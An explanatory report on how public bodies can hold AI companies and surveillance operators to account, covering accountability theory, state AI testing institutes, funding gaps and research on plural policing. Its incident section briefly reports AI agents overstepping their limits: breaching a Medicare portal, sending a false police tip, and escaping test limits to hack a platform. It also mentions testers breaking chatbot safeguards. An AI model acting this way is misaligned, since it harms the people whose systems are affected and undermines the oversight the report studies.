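# Overseeing powerful AI when private companies have more technical capacity than the state

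## What does it mean to hold an AI company to account, and what capacity does that take?

Public oversight of AI companies means finding out what they do, judging it, and attaching consequences to it. Regulators, courts and parliaments do the same for banks, airlines and drug makers. But AI companies often have more engineers, data and computing power, and far more inside knowledge, than the public bodies that oversee them. This problem arises both with companies that run AI surveillance systems and with companies that develop and deploy frontier AI. This report calls both kinds of company "operators".

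An AI surveillance network connects many cameras to software that recognises things in the pictures. Hunter (2022) describes how Vumacam, a South African company, uses its network to log the number plate of each vehicle that passes a camera and check it against a list, mostly of vehicles that their owners have reported stolen or that the list's compilers link to earlier crimes. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it on vast amounts of text and other data, using computing power that few organisations can afford. The same model can then write software, analyse documents or carry out long tasks on a computer.

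### Two cases

In 2020 Johannesburg's roads agency stopped taking applications to install CCTV along its roads, arguing that Vumacam's cameras intruded on privacy and that no law yet regulated them. The High Court ruled against the agency, whose power covered building work in the road reserve but not how a company collects and uses camera data (Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr, *Administrative bodies*, 2020). The city later introduced a by-law requiring owners to register private cameras that overlook public space, but repealed it within months (Moyo, *Joburg council scraps CCTV by-law after public outcry*, 2025). In November 2026 neighbouring Ekurhuleni was still asking owners to register their cameras and warning that it might remove any whose ownership it could not verify (Slater, *CCTV camera owners have until November 27 to register with Ekurhuleni*, 2026). A city that lacks a reliable list of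 cameras is far from being able to inspect the software behind them.

The second case began in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its frontier model Claude Mythos could beat humans at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that journalists asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with the company. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks. The BSI learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body with more than 100 technical staff, had already tested the model.

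The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited until September for access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. That was five months after the announcement and more than three months after Anthropic had agreed in principle to grant access. OpenAI, a rival developer, gave ENISA access to its new model within about a week of release. Anthropic was only partly responsible for the delay. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported in July that the promised access had not materialised after a US export ban.

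A private operator's customers can complain or leave, but much of the harm can fall on people who never bought anything. A driver has no contract with the company whose camera logs the car's plate, and a hospital has none with the developer of a frontier model that someone uses to find a flaw in the hospital's software. *Plural Policing and the Challenge of Democratic Accountability* (Lister and Jones, 2016) similarly argues that private policing in England and Wales serves the clients who pay for it, and that other people it harms have nowhere to complain.

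### Bovens's definition

Those others lack a forum in the sense used by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A relationship that lacks any of these elements is not accountability.

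The obligation may come from a statute, or the actor may impose it on itself, as with a voluntary audit, but the actor must feel bound to come forward. Scholars disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them but requires only that a sanction be possible, even if it is never used. Consequences can include bad publicity as well as fines, and someone else may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can report to a parliament that does. This matters for technical institutes that can test a model but cannot order its withdrawal.

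Bovens was writing about European public institutions, whose forums include elected bodies, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional associations, and interest groups or clients, but his definition is not limited to them. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies nearly the same test to AI systems themselves and finds that people often cannot question a system, let alone sanction it. The company operating the system is the natural actor to hold to account, because it can be licensed, pay a fine and send someone to a hearing.

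### An invented incident, stage by stage

Suppose a company runs plate-reading cameras across a city and sells the alerts to security firms. The cameras read a million plates a day, about 200 of them on cars on the watch list. The software wrongly flags one in 20,000 of the other cars, which makes about 50 false alerts a day. Then an update raises the rate to one in 2,000, or about 500 false alerts a day. Six weeks later, armed guards responding to a false alert force a car off the road and injure the driver. A committee of the city council, which can suspend the company's permits, summons the company. None of the committee's members has worked with such software.

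The company first informs the committee that its matching was more than 99.9 percent accurate throughout the period, which is true. Accuracy fell only from 99.995 to 99.95 percent with the update. But wanted cars are so rare among a million readings that this small drop sharply raised the share of alerts pointing to innocent cars, from one in five to five in seven. A statistician would have asked for the number of false alerts, but the committee does not.

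The committee then asks whether the company tested the update, and it did. An engineer would ask which plates it was tested on, how many of them were worn or dirty, and how similar two plates must be for the software to report a match. The engineer would then request the alert logs and run the same pictures through the old and new versions. The committee instead asks for "the data". The company replies that the logs contain trade secrets, and nobody on the committee can say which part of them it needs.

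To pass judgement, the committee needs a standard to judge against and needs to know what caused the failure. It has no agreed limit for false alerts, and the cause is disputed. The software supplier blames the camera company's settings, the camera company blames the guards, and the guards' employer blames the alert. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists it among the conditions under which accountability for AI fails, along with the shifting of blame to other actors, to users or to the AI system itself. One of Bovens's remedies is to hold the organisation as a whole answerable for the outcome, without first finding the guilty employee. This helps within one company, but less when three organisations are involved, as here, because somebody still has to trace the fault to the update.

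The committee has strong formal powers to impose consequences. It can suspend the permits, but that would end the 200 correct alerts along with the 500 false ones. It can order new training for the guards, but that would leave the software unchanged. If it orders the company to repair the fault, its only evidence of the repair will be another figure from the company.

Forums in this position tend to defer. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, recalls US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens admitting, during a technical case on emissions, that when he got so confused he went with the agency. Stevens lacked what Caputo calls scrutability, the ability of overseers to understand a decision and identify who is responsible for it. Caputo treats scrutability as a precondition of accountability, distinct from accountability itself. The article deals with courts reviewing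 expert agencies. When an agency oversees an AI company, the problem can occur twice, because the agency may not understand the company's decisions and the court may not understand the agency's.

Not every forum needs to match the expertise of the body it oversees. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which is mainly about AI agents far more capable than their overseers, uses central banks as a contrast. A legislature can hold a central bank to an inflation target because the outcome is public and legislators can assess it. The false-alert count could serve a similar purpose for a camera network, if somebody knew to demand it. Nobody has a measure as simple as the inflation rate for whether a frontier model might help an attacker next year.

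### What the capacity consists of

The committee lacked expertise, but it also faced an information asymmetry, which means that one party to a relationship knows relevant things that the other does not. The company knew what its logs contained and which tests it had skipped, and the committee did not. Expertise alone does not fix this, because a committee of engineers without the logs would have asked better questions but still lacked the answers. The asymmetry can extend to very basic facts. A reporter whose account of Vumacam appears on 1619 Education could not establish whether the company would add facial recognition to its network. The Next Web noted that when ENISA did get Mythos, neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which configuration ENISA was testing, although different versions can give different results.

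A public body can have some parts of the capacity for oversight and lack others. It first needs staff who know what to ask. The Decoder attributes much of Britain's lead over the EU to recruitment. The British institute can pay above standard public rates, while the EU's AI Office has lost candidates because of rigid pay and months of internal procedure. A public body also needs access to information, including documents, logs, test results, interviews with employees and the system itself. This access depends partly on what the company has recorded. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies Bovens's model to algorithmic systems and treats record-keeping as the source of the accounts that actors give to forums. If a company deletes a log after 30 days, no forum can later settle questions that depend on it.

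An evaluator with access to a model also needs computing power and tools to test it. Testing a frontier model properly may require running it thousands of times on difficult tasks, with software that sets the tasks, records what the model does and scores the results. The council committee would have needed only a modest computer, both versions of the matching program and a set of plate pictures whose correct readings it already knew. All of this needs continued funding, because a test of last year's model reveals little about the current one. Staff, information, computing power, tools and money together make up technical capacity.

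Legal authority, a separate matter, is the power to demand documents, enter premises, compel answers, fine, or stop a product. A state can have a great deal of it and little other capacity. The US government, for example, was able to halt a product before it had set up a regular way of examining one. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two new models, and the company took both offline within days of unveiling them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the federal scheme for vetting such models before release was voluntary and still unfinished.

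The EU shows the same imbalance in a milder form. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson promising to obtain Mythos if necessary once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The powers took effect on schedule, but the team that began enforcing them had 36 people, according to The Next Web. ENISA gained access in September, but it is unclear whether the new powers led to this or Anthropic would have granted it anyway.

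Britain has the opposite problem. Its institute has skilled staff and a record of tests, but it relies on companies to hand over their models, and its staff are of limited use when companies don't. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold models back from British testers until it was sure that US systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British minister said in October that access would continue (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

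### Transparency, control and good behaviour

People often use "accountability" for three other things, and each can exist without it.

Transparency gives everyone information but doesn't oblige anyone to use it. If an operator publishes a frank report on its own failures, outsiders learn something, and a forum may later use the report. But publishing it doesn't bring the company before anyone who can question it. Bovens therefore treats openness as a very important prerequisite for accountability, but not as accountability itself.

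Control means having power over someone, through orders, laws or financial incentives. The American order of June 2026 was a strong form of control. It would also have been accountability if it had resulted from a procedure in which the company explained its conduct and the government tested the explanation. A state that controls companies without hearing their explanations may stop the wrong product, or may stop the right one without learning anything about the next.

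Accountability is hardest to distinguish from good behaviour, because people who praise an "accountable company" usually mean that it acts responsibly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) separates accountability as a virtue of the actor from accountability as a mechanism that connects actor and forum. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos may well have been prudent, but it was the company's own decision. For that reason, The Decoder reports, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies and not regulators were choosing how to handle such risks. An organisation can also be held to account without doing its work well. Bovens describes an "accountability trap", in which organisations under frequent scrutiny get better at satisfying their forums without getting better at their work.

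### Capture without bribery

Even a forum that can question, judge and punish may be captured. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Bribes or the hope of a well-paid job later can cause it, but dependence on the industry's knowledge may be enough on its own.

Suppose the council in the invented city sets up a camera inspectorate with four staff. The company already has a definition of a false alert and millions of test pictures, both of which the inspectors need. When they cannot follow an update, the engineer who wrote it visits and explains it patiently and honestly. Nobody lies or pays a bribe. After two years, the inspectorate measures what the company measures and regards the company's usual error rate as normal. A resident who complains now sounds to the inspectors like someone who does not understand the system.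 The inspectors also know that a critical report could end the engineer's visits, which they depend on to do their work.

Research on public bodies gives this picture some support. Bovens summarises a study by Thomas Schillemans of boards that oversee semi-independent government agencies. The boards received important documents early, asked hard questions and gave advice that agency directors took seriously, so the agencies learned from them. But the boards were a poor check on the agencies, because they often "go native" and come to share the agency's outlook. The agencies had no shareholders, so the study shows that closeness can weaken oversight even where nobody stands to profit, though not how often this happens with AI companies.

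The same closeness is hard to avoid in AI, where much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Britain's institute built its reputation partly by hiring well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it needs the companies' cooperation to test each new model. Neither fact is evidence of capture, and without such hires the institute would have been far less able to test models. A better test of independence is whether an overseer can reach a conclusion the company dislikes, using evidence the company did not select, and still get access to the next model.

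## How wide is the gap between AI companies and their public overseers, and can the state close it?

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-funded public bodies that test frontier AI, but it is tiny compared with the companies whose models it tests. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Government backing totals £360 million, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

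Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a far smaller budget. Estimates range from about $10 million a year (The New York Times) to $15 million (the think tank IFP). NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, puts the figure at $11 million, about an eighth of the British figure, in its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), and wants to raise it to $28 million in 2027. Jay Obernolte, a congressman whose bill would write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

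The EU's AI Office has more people but also more kinds of work. Earlier in 2026, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Forkast puts the total at about 165 after a later expansion. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

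The companies work with far larger sums. OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI (*Announcing The Stargate Project*, 2025). The British institute has priority access to public computers worth a little over £1.5 billion, or $2 billion, which it shares with other researchers. The planned investment for one company is about 250 times the value of those computers. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that the private sector holds nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into private-sector jobs.

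The gap in staff is narrower than the gap in money. The leading developers employ thousands of people, but most of them build or sell products or run the business. A hundred specialists at a public overseer is probably a respectable number compared with a company's teams that look for dangerous behaviour.

Testing a model also takes far less computing power than training one, but a tester with little money can still reach the wrong answer. The institute warned in July that cheap tests may understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult attack once in 200 attempts on average. A tester who can afford only 20 attempts will see no success about 90 percent of the time and may report that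 the model can't do it. With 1,000 attempts, which a well-funded attacker can afford, the chance of seeing no success falls below 1 percent.

### What each body can demand

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to demand anything. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2026), reported in July that the institute had secured access agreements with the major developers, but how much those agreements cover is less clear. The institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", while The New York Times found that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. If both are true, the privileged access does not cover training.

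CAISI also works by voluntary agreement, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Other parts of the US government have a great deal of leverage. By July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). So CAISI, whose job is to measure models, has little power, and the offices with power do much of their work out of public view, under a review framework that the White House has not published. In June, US Senator Budd wrote to two senior officials about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the reports were right, the public would learn less about frontier models even as the state learned more.

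Only the EU's office has broad powers written into law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. But the office must first build a case that can withstand a legal challenge from the company, and its enforcement team of 36 has to cover every developer in the market.

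### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 Britain found out how much its access to new AI models depended on others. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute. Anthropic had said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched further models, which the institute reportedly would not get either. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as Anthropic's second such refusal in a month.

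By then it was public that the White House had asked both companies to hold their models back. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official told Politico that the policy was for American agencies to test every new frontier model first, "because they're American companies". It is hard to tell whether Anthropic would have submitted Mythos 5.1 without that policy. According to the first reports, the company declined, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes its decision to the White House.

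The administration dropped its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and access resumed after 17 days. By then the September models had launched, so the institute could no longer test them before release. In April it had published its findings on the first Mythos just six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its staff were just as able in September, but Britain had no law to invoke against the companies or Washington.

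### Incidents that the state learned of late

An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

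In July one of Anthropic's Claude models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, without having any real information about a case. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police complained about the two months it took to detect and report the tip.

British legislators were in no better position. On 4 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) to ask about several OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The committee described the incident as widely reported. In answer to a parliamentary question months earlier about what mechanisms gave the institute systematic information on AI incidents in critical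 infrastructure, Narayan (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) said that close collaboration with industry enabled information-sharing, but he named no reporting channel.

The authorities in Canberra and Philadelphia did not know that an AI agent was responsible, and the developer held the records that could show it. More model testers would not have helped, since the Medicare portal belonged to the state and the police already had the tip. A law requiring developers to report such incidents within days would cost much less than an institute. Governments have started to move toward reporting duties. The US president's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan planned to tighten reporting rules for companies that run critical infrastructure.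 But those companies are the likely victims, and they can't report that an AI agent has been inside their systems if they don't know it.

### Where the state knows more

The state sometimes knows more about a model's weaknesses than the company that built it. The British institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and The New York Times reported that it had found major safety gaps in every leading one. Its testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and Narayan told parliament that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed a large number before release. These developers had run their own tests but had either missed the faults or not thought them worth fixing.

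Most of these figures come from the institute and its ministry, which have a budget to defend, and the institute keeps much of its research private. Outsiders can't judge how serious the typical vulnerability was. But The New York Times watched the testers get past a chatbot's refusals to answer a dangerous biological question, so the basic claim has some independent support.

A public tester also sees models from rival companies, often before release, and can compare them on the same tasks, whereas a developer can normally see only its own unreleased models. The state also has intelligence services. When a company finds that its model could help plan an attack, those services may know who is planning one. Butcher reports that the heads of Britain's three main agencies warned ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI to attack sensitive infrastructure. Geoffrey Irving, a former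 chief scientist of the institute, said that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. A government that tracks such thieves is better placed than a company to judge that.

Knowing about a danger doesn't remove it. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained in parliament that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The institute had no power to block Grok's release, whatever it found.

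### Pay scales and secondments

Britain supplements salaries to recruit its own AI experts. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advert from August 2026, lists a base salary of £74,605 for the top grade and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which nearly doubles it to £145,000. The lowest listed grade starts at £65,000. The employer's pension contribution applies only to the base. The post is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists, so the institute can offer more without raising salaries across the civil service.

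This costs little by AI standards. A hundred people paid an average of £110,000 cost £11 million a year, a sixth of the institute's budget. Paying each of them another £100,000 would cost £10 million more, one twelfth of the extra money ministers promised in October. Even that raise wouldn't match the multimillion-dollar packages some staff gave up. The institute therefore depends on people willing to accept lower pay for a while, which some of them call a "tour of duty".

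Such people tend to leave again. A tester who expects to apply to OpenAI in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Rules on shareholdings and future jobs reduce the conflict but leave the people who accept them worse off. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. The New York Times reported in May that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. Strict rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

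A secondment is quicker. Another employer lends the government a specialist for a fixed period. This suits universities and intelligence agencies, which gain from the experience and don't sell frontier models. It suits AI companies much less, because their specialists would be judging either the company they will return to or one of its competitors.

Overall, though, the federal government is cutting its expert workforce while adopting AI more widely, according to Caputo. Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, and the kinds of staff they are losing include people who could check those systems.

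### Computing power and who pays for it

Public computers are by far the most expensive item on the list, though most of that spending supports other research. They let a government test models whose files are freely available and build its own testing tools without asking anyone's permission. They help less with closed models, because a developer rarely hands over the files of its best model and an outside tester usually has to run it on the developer's machines.

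Companies can fill the gap with donations. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer a new British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). That is three times the institute's annual budget. The credits go to a different programme, and defending against pathogens is a good use for them. But if the two companies refused a test, the government would have to confront them while relying partly on their donations to run a laboratory.

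An industry levy raises money without that dependence if the law fixes the amount and the company can't withhold it. A levy of 0.1 percent on a developer with revenue of $30 billion would bring in $30 million a year, more than CAISI's whole requested budget for 2027. The EU already charges very large online platforms for supervision under its Digital Services Act, and South Africa funds its private security regulator through fees.

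A levy's success depends on its design. The EU caps its platform fee at 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide annual net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. The same formula for AI would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, when both were losing money. Meta and TikTok also challenged how the Commission had calculated their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set its method in the wrong kind of legal act. A levy on revenue would cover companies that make a loss, but the regulator's income would still rise and fall with the industry's.

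### Inspectors who stay on the premises

American regulators have long put their own people inside powerful companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s. They work there every day, watch the control room, follow repairs and report to the commission. As of 2025, NRC regulations required plants to give inspectors rent-free office space and access equivalent to that of regular employees, and barred staff from announcing that an inspector had arrived. The plants pay for all this. In 2025 the NRC charged each operating reactor more than $5 million a year, plus over $300 for each hour of inspection.

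Inspectors who live beside a plant can grow close to the people they oversee, which leads to capture, so the NRC has limited how many years an inspector may stay at one site. That limit did not protect decisions made at the regulator's head office. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only the thin stainless-steel lining at that spot. The NRC had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection. Its inspector general concluded in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) that the NRC had made that decision largely to spare the owner money.

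Large banks have resident examiners too. Federal law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and fees from banks pay for the examinations. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred to the banks, and one person he interviewed reported seeing regulatory capture begin within weeks.

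Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 for a different reason. Its supervisors had seen much of the trouble but were too slow to force the bank to fix it. They had issued 31 warnings that the bank had not resolved, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

AI companies would be cheap to cover this way. Four residents at each of six developers, on the British institute's top salary, would cost about £3.5 million a year before overheads. They would need permission to read test results, incident logs and internal messages, and enough skill to know what mattered. If anyone inside OpenAI had known of the Medicare breach, residents with this access would probably have reported it sooner. Twenty-four people with that skill would equal nearly a quarter of the institute's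 technical staff, and they would have to keep up with systems that change much faster than a reactor.

### Public capacity first

A government short of experts can pay outsiders to do the checking, or make the companies pay them, but it must still decide what the outsiders check, read their reports and notice what is missing. In the invented camera case, a long audit report would have been little help to the city council committee, because none of its members would have thought to ask whether the auditor had tested dirty plates. A government also can't tell a careful auditor from a careless one unless some of its own people could do the work. This is the main reason to build public capacity before relying on private checks. Building it takes a few hundred good people, and the government doesn't need to match OpenAI.

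The institute's six-day report on Mythos suggests that public testers can move quickly once they have a model and are free to test it as they choose. The usual objection is that the state is too slow, but the delays cited are in reorganising departments and writing rules. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that a government reorganisation affecting the institute would take 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. In an American example from Caputo, regulators took three years, and worked through 700,000 comments, to change one number in an air-quality standard. Caputo also thinks that AI could reduce the work of understanding large technical records, which would help small teams most. However, an overseer that relied on one company's model to examine that company would need another way to check the answers.

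A more serious difficulty is that public experts answer to governments, which have their own interests. The reported order to CAISI to stop publishing would have come from its superiors in government, not from industry. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court also ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. An American AI regulator, however good its staff, would therefore have little defence against a president who wanted a particular company left alone.

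Public testers also need a body to hold them to account, and the British institute has sometimes been slow to meet one. In a letter of 7 September 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had left the committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The date the institute finally offered fell in a parliamentary recess.

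## What has research on plural policing found about controlling private security?

Governments dealt with large private companies in policing long before they faced them in AI. In *The New Structure of Policing*, a review for the US Justice Department, Bayley and Shearing (2001) judged that private guards outnumbered police officers in most democracies. Criminologists call this plural policing, because the state, companies and community groups share the work of keeping people safe. A state monopoly on policing is fairly recent. Prussia let its landowning aristocrats police their own estates until German unification in 1871, and policing in England stayed largely in private hands until well into the 19th century.

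### Private places open to the public

The criminologists Clifford Shearing and Philip Stenning strongly influenced modern research on private security. *Modern Private Security* (Shearing and Stenning, 1981) examined why the industry had grown so fast. Their best-known explanation is "mass private property", meaning privately owned places, such as shopping malls, that make money only if the public routinely comes in. A mall's owner controls an area as large as several streets, can decide under property law who may enter, and has good commercial reasons to pay for guards. As people spent more time in such places, they came under private rules without any parliament having voted to privatise policing.

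Two years later, Shearing and Stenning (1983), in *Private Security*, argued that guards had moved into the traditional territory of the police and were changing the nature of social control. They described private security as having a "client-defined mandate", as Lister and Jones recall. While a police officer who sees a theft has an offence to deal with, a guard works for a client who wants to lose less stock and may prefer to ban the thief quietly without calling the police.

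The theory was developed in North America, and *Urban change and policing* questions how well it fits Western Europe, where law, society and the economy differ. Kempa, Stenning and Wood (2004) later reworked it in *Policing Communal Spaces* after reviewing studies from around the world. Land ownership can't be the whole explanation, since guards in England and Wales now also patrol residential streets and town centres. Governments also helped the industry grow by buying its services. By 1998, according to Bayley and Shearing, local governments had hired private patrols in 18 of Britain's 43 police force areas.

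### Who orders, who acts and who answers

Bayley and Shearing's main contribution was to separate the auspices of policing from its providers. The auspices decide that they need policing and what it should achieve, while the providers do the work. People rarely noticed the difference because a government that runs its own police force is both.

Suppose a property company owns a mall and pays a security firm for 20 guards. The owner is the auspice and the firm is the provider. The owner's house rules forbid groups of more than four teenagers. One Saturday a guard tells five 16-year-olds to leave. One of them refuses, so the guard takes him by the arm, photographs him and bans him for a year.

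The guard answers to a supervisor, and the firm answers to the owner under its contract. The owner answers to its investors and, in practice, to the shops that rent space. If the shops dislike what happened, the owner can hire another firm. All these relationships can work well without anyone answering to the boy. He can sue or report an assault, but he will probably lose if the guard used little force and the law lets the owner exclude anyone it likes. If the mall contains the town's only cinema and its bus station, a year's ban is a heavy penalty, and a court would have heard his side before imposing a similar one.

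Bayley and Shearing found that in many places, governments mostly try to prevent crime by punishing people, while private bodies do it by controlling who gets in. Excluding someone doesn't require a trial, so the protections that surround punishment don't apply.

Some American police departments let off-duty officers work in uniform for private employers. If the owner hires these officers instead, the boy can complain to the police department about their conduct, but the owner still sets the rule about teenagers. If the city council hires the original firm to patrol the square outside and imposes the same rule there, the boy's parents can vote against the councillors responsible. "Privatisation" describes these arrangements poorly, and Bayley and Shearing prefer "multilateralisation".

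The distinction matters when designing a regulator. Lister and Jones explain that Britain's Security Industry Authority (SIA) licenses individual guards after checking their training and criminal records. The SIA could take away this guard's licence, but it has no power over a mall's rule on how many teenagers may walk around together. Without that rule, the guard would not have touched the boy.

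### The state as one node among several

Criminologists disagreed about the state's place among these many auspices and providers. Les Johnston and Clifford Shearing developed an approach called nodal governance. A node is any organised body that tries to shape how secure people are, and the state police are one node among many. Researchers map the nodes in a place and ask how each thinks about security, what methods and resources it has, and which institutions it acts through. For the mall, the map would include the owner, the security firm, the larger shops, the insurer, the council and the nearest police station.

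The approach encourages people to look for useful capacity outside the state. Shearing and others have described peace committees in Zwelethemba, a poor community in South Africa, where residents deliberate together about their security problems. In earlier work that Lister and Jones discuss, Bayley and Shearing proposed that governments could give poor communities vouchers or block grants to buy security, so that the rich would not be the only ones with a choice.

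Critics object that the state differs from a mall owner because it makes the law under which everyone else owns property and signs contracts, and because people who can't pay for protection have nobody else to turn to. They argue that a theory that places the state beside companies and residents' groups could make it easier for governments to stop protecting those people. Shearing (2007), in *Policing our future*, replied that readers had misunderstood him. He said that "one node among many" was a starting point for analysis, and that he and Johnston had never claimed that the state had no more influence than other nodes, or that it should have no more. In his view, the state's influence varies from place to place, and researchers have to find out how much it has in each.

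The reply deals with the misreading, but a legislature can't use a map of who has influence to decide who should have the last word. Shearing and Bayley addressed that question in 2001 and gave government a large role. They wanted it to keep the tasks of regulating providers, auditing them, and helping new forms of policing grow where people lack protection. By auditing they meant finding out how much protection each area and social class gets from all providers together, and how good it is. They wrote that governments did not yet have the capacity to do this, but also that only governments have the authority and capacity to decide whether new arrangements are accountable enough and to correct them. They were therefore relying on a capacity that governments still had to build.

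### The state as anchor

Ian Loader and Neil Walker defend a stronger role for the state, an approach they call anchored pluralism. They accept that companies and community groups will do some of the policing, but think the state can and should remain the anchor that keeps policing in line with the public interest.

Loader and Walker call a public good "thin" if people share it only because they can't produce it alone. They call security "thick" because providing it together helps to make people into a community. They argue that whoever organises policing therefore also influences who counts as a member and who counts as a threat, so if security is left to the market, paying customers will decide this for everyone else. They conclude that only a state can create a public interest in policing and sustain it against market pressure.

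Loader has also proposed "policing commissions" to do this. As Lister and Jones describe them, some members would be elected and others appointed so that all social groups have a voice. A commission would license providers, pay for extra policing in neglected areas and make sure everyone gets a fair share. It could look at the mall's guards, the council's wardens and the police together, which no body in England and Wales can do now. Lister and Jones doubt that the elected police and crime commissioners could do this job, partly because they would be regulating a market in which they buy policing themselves.

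South African history is a problem for anchored pluralism. Under apartheid the state organised policing thoroughly, but in the interests of a minority. Loader and Walker themselves call the state a bully that takes sides and tends towards stupidity. But they think radical critics underestimate how open political systems are to change, and spend more effort condemning state policing than working out how to civilise it. South Africa replaced its government in 1994, but the private security industry then grew rapidly, just as the police were supposed to start serving everyone, so a more democratic state did not automatically become a stronger anchor.

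### Police who serve "a public"

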